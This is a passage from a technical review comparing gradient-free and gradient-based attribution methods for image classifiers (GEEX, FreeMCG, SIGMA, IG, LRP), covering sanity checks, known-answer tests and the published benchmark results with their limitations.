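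Stability tests change the input slightly and measure how much the attribution map changes. Large changes suggest that the scores are mostly noise. But stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that returned the same map for every photograph would be perfectly stable. A faithful map should change if the alteration changes how the classifier reaches its decision.

Methods that use random queries need extra care because their maps contain sampling error. If GEEX reuses the same noise patterns for the original and the altered photograph, its two maps will share much of this error and look more alike than they should. Drawing new patterns for each map would reveal the error. Similarly, Henry and colleagues calculate the standard error of each pixel's score across SIGMA's random paths, and show that the maps become cleaner as the number of paths rises from 20 to 2,000.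 A low standard error shows that the scores are repeatable, but not that they are correct.

Another test replaces the model's trained weights with random ones, usually one layer at a time from the output back to the input. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned.

This test is particularly useful for methods that move through a latent space, because the generator can produce a convincing pattern by itself. For example, the earlier rule divides each change in output among the pixels in proportion to how much each one changed. On a straight path, each pixel's share is the same at every step, so the map for a trained classifier is identical to the map for a random one apart from its overall size and sign, which the test would reveal.

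Users of a hosted model can't randomise its weights, but they can shuffle the recorded outputs among the queries and recalculate the map without making extra queries. With FreeMCG, the shuffled map would still be a combination of differences between realistic images. If it looked as structured as the original map, the original's structure would not be evidence that the classifier uses those features.

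Results for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) show that comparing maps can also miss changes inside the network. LRP is a white-box method that passes the output back through the layers, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a share of 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.4 and 0.2.

*Playing the Network Backward* reports that one form of LRP still produced maps with a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after all the weights of ViT-B/16 had been replaced. But the routes by which credit travels through the network had changed about as much as they differ between two random networks. Similar maps can therefore come from very different calculations, perhaps because the photograph's content also shapes the map.

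### Completeness error and agreement with true gradients

A completeness error can be a sign of too few steps or a biased gradient estimate, but the scores for individual pixels may be wrong even when their total is correct.

The error is also a poor basis for comparing GEEX, FreeMCG and SIGMA. SIGMA's error is zero by construction, FreeMCG has no total to match, and GEEX's error mixes sampling noise with bias.

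With white-box access to a test model, researchers can compare estimated gradients with true ones. If both use the same path and baseline, any difference must come from the estimate. This is the most direct way to measure what a method loses by using only queries.

A single measure of agreement can still hide important errors. Suppose the true scores of three features are 10, 1 and 0, and a method returns 10, 0 and 1. The cosine similarity is 0.99, but the method assigns importance to a feature the model does not use and none to one the model does use.

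Researchers often compare a gradient-free map with one from integrated gradients (IG). Cai and Wunder show that GEEX and IG produce similar maps for small pictures of clothing. For a picture classified as trousers, both highlight the legs. For a dress, both highlight the lower middle, where trousers would have a gap. RISE's maps are too blurred to show these details.

The resemblance shows that GEEX imitates IG well, but IG itself may be unfaithful. Miglani and colleagues' results on saturation, described earlier, suggest that much of an IG map can be noise. A method that removed this noise would agree less with IG and might rank the pixels better. GEEX scored higher than IG in Cai and Wunder's deletion tests on small images, so closer agreement would probably have lowered its score there.

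### Tests with known answers

A synthetic test uses a model whose correct scores are known in advance. De Mijolla and colleagues ran one with simple shapes, where they knew the rule that the model followed. Such tests can catch errors that deletion curves miss, including scores of the wrong size or sign.

Cai and Wunder illustrate GEEX with a function of one variable. The whole change in output is due to that variable, so the example tests how well GEEX adds up gradients along the path, but not how it divides credit among features, which may be the harder task.

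Whether an attribution is correct can also depend on what the scores are supposed to mean. Kim and colleagues illustrate FreeMCG with the function $f = -x + y^2$, whose gradient is $(-1, 2y)$, and sample points along a curve. They count the estimated gradient as a success because it points along the curve, as FreeMCG intends, but it would be an error for someone who wanted the gradient of $f$ itself.

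For photographs, researchers could stamp a small mark on every training picture of a fireboat and on no others. If the trained classifier labels any picture with the mark as a fireboat, but doesn't label boats without it as fireboats, a faithful map should highlight the mark. This test would be hard for latent-space methods, because a generator trained on ordinary photographs might not reproduce the mark. A method that passes could still do poorly on natural features, which are larger and more closely related to each other.

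### How the three methods were tested

The researchers who developed GEEX, FreeMCG and SIGMA also published the main comparisons of these methods with others. Those comparisons use different classifiers, tests and baseline methods, so scores from one can't be compared with scores from another.

| | GEEX | FreeMCG | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs gradients of $f$ | No | No | Yes, for scoring |
| Explained models | Small convolutional network, InceptionV3 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, InceptionV3, MobileNetV2, ViT-B/16 |
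| Data | MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, ImageNet | ImageNet, chest X-rays | ImageNet, lung scans, baggage X-rays |
| Number of images | Not given in the main paper | Not given for the deletion test | 1,000 per dataset |
| Gradient-based opponents | SmoothGrad, IG | Plain gradient, IG, Input×Gradient | IG, Guided IG, IG2 |
| Cost per image | 5,000 queries | About 700 queries | Seven paths, with two queries and one gradient per step |

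### GEEX: ahead on small images, behind on photographs

On digits and clothing, GEEX had a slightly higher AOPC than IG:

| Data and fill | SmoothGrad | IG | GEEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, black | 0.884 | 0.943 | 0.947 |
| Digits, noise | 0.845 | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| Clothing, black | 0.840 | 0.928 | 0.935 |
| Clothing, noise | 0.834 | 0.922 | 0.936 |

Cai and Wunder attribute this lead to GEEX's denser coverage of the path, since IG evaluates gradients at a limited number of points. If they are right, IG should match GEEX when it uses more steps, which would take little compute for such small networks.

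GEEX's averaging over noisy images may also help. A white-box user can estimate the same scores by combining IG with SmoothGrad, with much less sampling error because the gradients are exact. Cai and Wunder mention that SmoothGrad can be combined with other methods but test it only by itself, so their results don't show that queries can beat gradients when both use the same kind of smoothing.

On ImageNet photographs, IG outperformed GEEX with both fills. GEEX's score moved closer to IG's as the number of queries increased, which suggests that sampling noise explains much of the gap. With the same number of queries, GEEX did better than LIME and RISE in all six combinations of dataset and fill.

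### FreeMCG: stable maps and weak opponents

In the ROAD deletion test, removing pixels in FreeMCG's order lowered the classifier's performance faster than removing them in the order given by the plain gradient, IG or Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. This was true for both ImageNet photographs and chest X-rays. Kim and colleagues show the results only as curves, so it is hard to judge how much faster the performance fell. For the X-rays, they measured the probability of the original class instead of accuracy, because the classifier started with lower accuracy and had only six classes.

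They treat SHAP as a "gold standard" in this test because its curve fell fastest. But SHAP may have done well partly because it computes its scores by removing regions of the image, and ROAD also evaluates scores by removing pixels. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that removal-based methods naturally do well on such tests, and that these methods did better than FreeMCG.

FreeMCG had the most stable maps. The table gives each method's maximum sensitivity and entropy, where lower values mean more stable and more concentrated maps:

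| Method | Maximum sensitivity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.16 | 10.40 |
| IG | 2.51 | 10.08 |
| Input×Gradient | 2.80 | 10.05 |
| RISE | 0.71 | 10.53 |
| SHAP | 17.16 | 10.58 |
| FreeMCG | 0.60 | 10.41 |

SHAP was the least stable method by a wide margin, although Kim and colleagues use it as their standard for faithfulness. The stability and faithfulness tests therefore measure different things. FreeMCG may be stable largely because it adds a lot of noise to the photograph before generating neighbours, so a tiny change to the photograph hardly affects them.

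IG and Input×Gradient had slightly more concentrated maps than FreeMCG, but Kim and colleagues do not consider the differences in entropy meaningful.

Kim and colleagues also compared FreeMCG's counterfactuals with those of DVCE and LDCE, two diffusion-based methods that use the classifier's gradients. They made 1,000 counterfactuals from ImageNet photographs with each method. The gradient-based methods changed the classifier's decision to the intended class more often, in 85.8% of images for DVCE and 61.7% for LDCE, compared with 51.5% for FreeMCG.

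However, people saw more change towards the new class in FreeMCG's images, rating them 3.74 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.38 for DVCE and 2.59 for LDCE. Kim and colleagues conclude that the gradient-based methods often fool the classifier without making a visible difference. But they didn't test a stronger version of DVCE that uses an adversarially robust classifier to avoid this problem.

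### SIGMA: a comparison between white-box methods

SIGMA's results show how much the ranking of gradient-based methods varies. They provide no evidence about gradient-free scoring, because SIGMA scores pixels with true gradients.

Henry and colleagues used the Softmax Information Curve, an insertion test that tracks the classifier's confidence as parts of the image return. The areas under the curve for ImageNet were as follows, with higher values better:

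| Classifier | IG | Guided IG | IG2 | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.76 | 0.73 | – | 0.75 |

IG came last on ResNet-50 and first on ViT-B/16. Some gaps between methods are only 0.01, and the results have no error bars. The average of 1,000 scores between 0 and 1 can have a standard error of up to 0.016. Running the methods on the same images makes the comparison more precise, but the smallest gaps may still be due to chance.

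IG also located nodules in lung scans more accurately than SIGMA, judged against areas marked by radiologists. Its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the marked area for 94% of images, compared with 58% for SIGMA. The overlap with the marked area was 0.23 for IG and 0.20 for SIGMA. SIGMA did slightly better in the insertion test, scoring 0.76 to IG's 0.72.

The localisation results reversed for baggage X-rays. IG's highest-scoring pixel fell on the prohibited item in 23% of images, compared with 53% for Guided IG and 58% for SIGMA. The black baseline may help explain the difference, because IG multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from black, which favours bright areas. Lung nodules usually look bright against dark surroundings, while dense objects in baggage often look dark against a light background.

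IG might have scored higher on ImageNet too with a different baseline. In the ResNet18 tests described earlier, replacing the black baseline with a blurred copy of the photograph almost doubled IG's DiffID. SIGMA also averages its maps over seven random paths, while IG follows only one, so averaging IG over several noisy copies of the photograph would have made the comparison fairer.

### How much the choice of opponent matters

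A gradient-free method can appear to beat gradient-based methods if the baselines are weak. The ViT-B/16 results in *Playing the Network Backward* show this clearly because they include one black-box method, KernelSHAP, and gradient-based methods of very different strength. LRP-γ is a form of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions, and AttnLRP is designed for transformers.

| Method | Share of attribution inside object | Pixel flipping | Maximum sensitivity | Seconds per image |
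|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 | 1.290 | 0.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 | 0.597 | 1.12 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 6.64 | 0.300 | 0.08 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 | 0.456 | 0.10 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 7.50 | 0.897 | 6.71 |

Pixel flipping is a deletion test over the first 20% of removals. Lower values are better for both pixel flipping and maximum sensitivity.

KernelSHAP takes longer than the plain gradient but beats it on all three quality measures. However, SmoothGrad does better than KernelSHAP on pixel flipping and stability, and both forms of LRP do better on all three measures, so black-box access seems to limit quality as well as speed. AttnLRP improves pixel flipping by 1.65 over the plain gradient, almost three times KernelSHAP's improvement.

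This benchmark was also designed more carefully than most to treat the methods equally. Every adjustable method was tuned on 50 photographs outside the test set, then run once on the test set with the chosen settings. The table uses the settings that gave the best localisation, so some methods might do better on pixel flipping with other settings.

The same concern applies to FreeMCG, whose attributions were not compared with those of the gradient-based methods SmoothGrad, Guided IG or LRP. FreeMCG's maximum sensitivity was 3.6 times lower than the plain gradient's. On ViT-B/16, LRP-γ's was 4.3 times lower than the plain gradient's. The classifiers and images differ, so this doesn't prove that LRP is more stable than FreeMCG. But FreeMCG's lead over the plain gradient and IG is not enough to show that it is more stable than gradient-based methods in general.

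GEEX was compared with SmoothGrad and IG, but not with Guided IG, LRP or the combination of SmoothGrad and IG. SIGMA was compared only with other path methods, which excludes SmoothGrad and LRP. None of the three comparisons included EIG or MIG, which use true gradients along a latent path. Including them would help to separate the effect of using a generative model from the effect of estimating gradients.

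Speed is harder to compare because neither GEEX's nor FreeMCG's main paper reports a time per image. KernelSHAP's settings correspond to 2,208 queries per photograph, at about 3 milliseconds each. At that rate, GEEX's 5,000 queries would take about 15 seconds. FreeMCG's 700 queries would take about 2 seconds, plus the time to run the diffusion network 700 times. AttnLRP takes a tenth of a second. A hosted model would add network delays and possibly a charge for each query.
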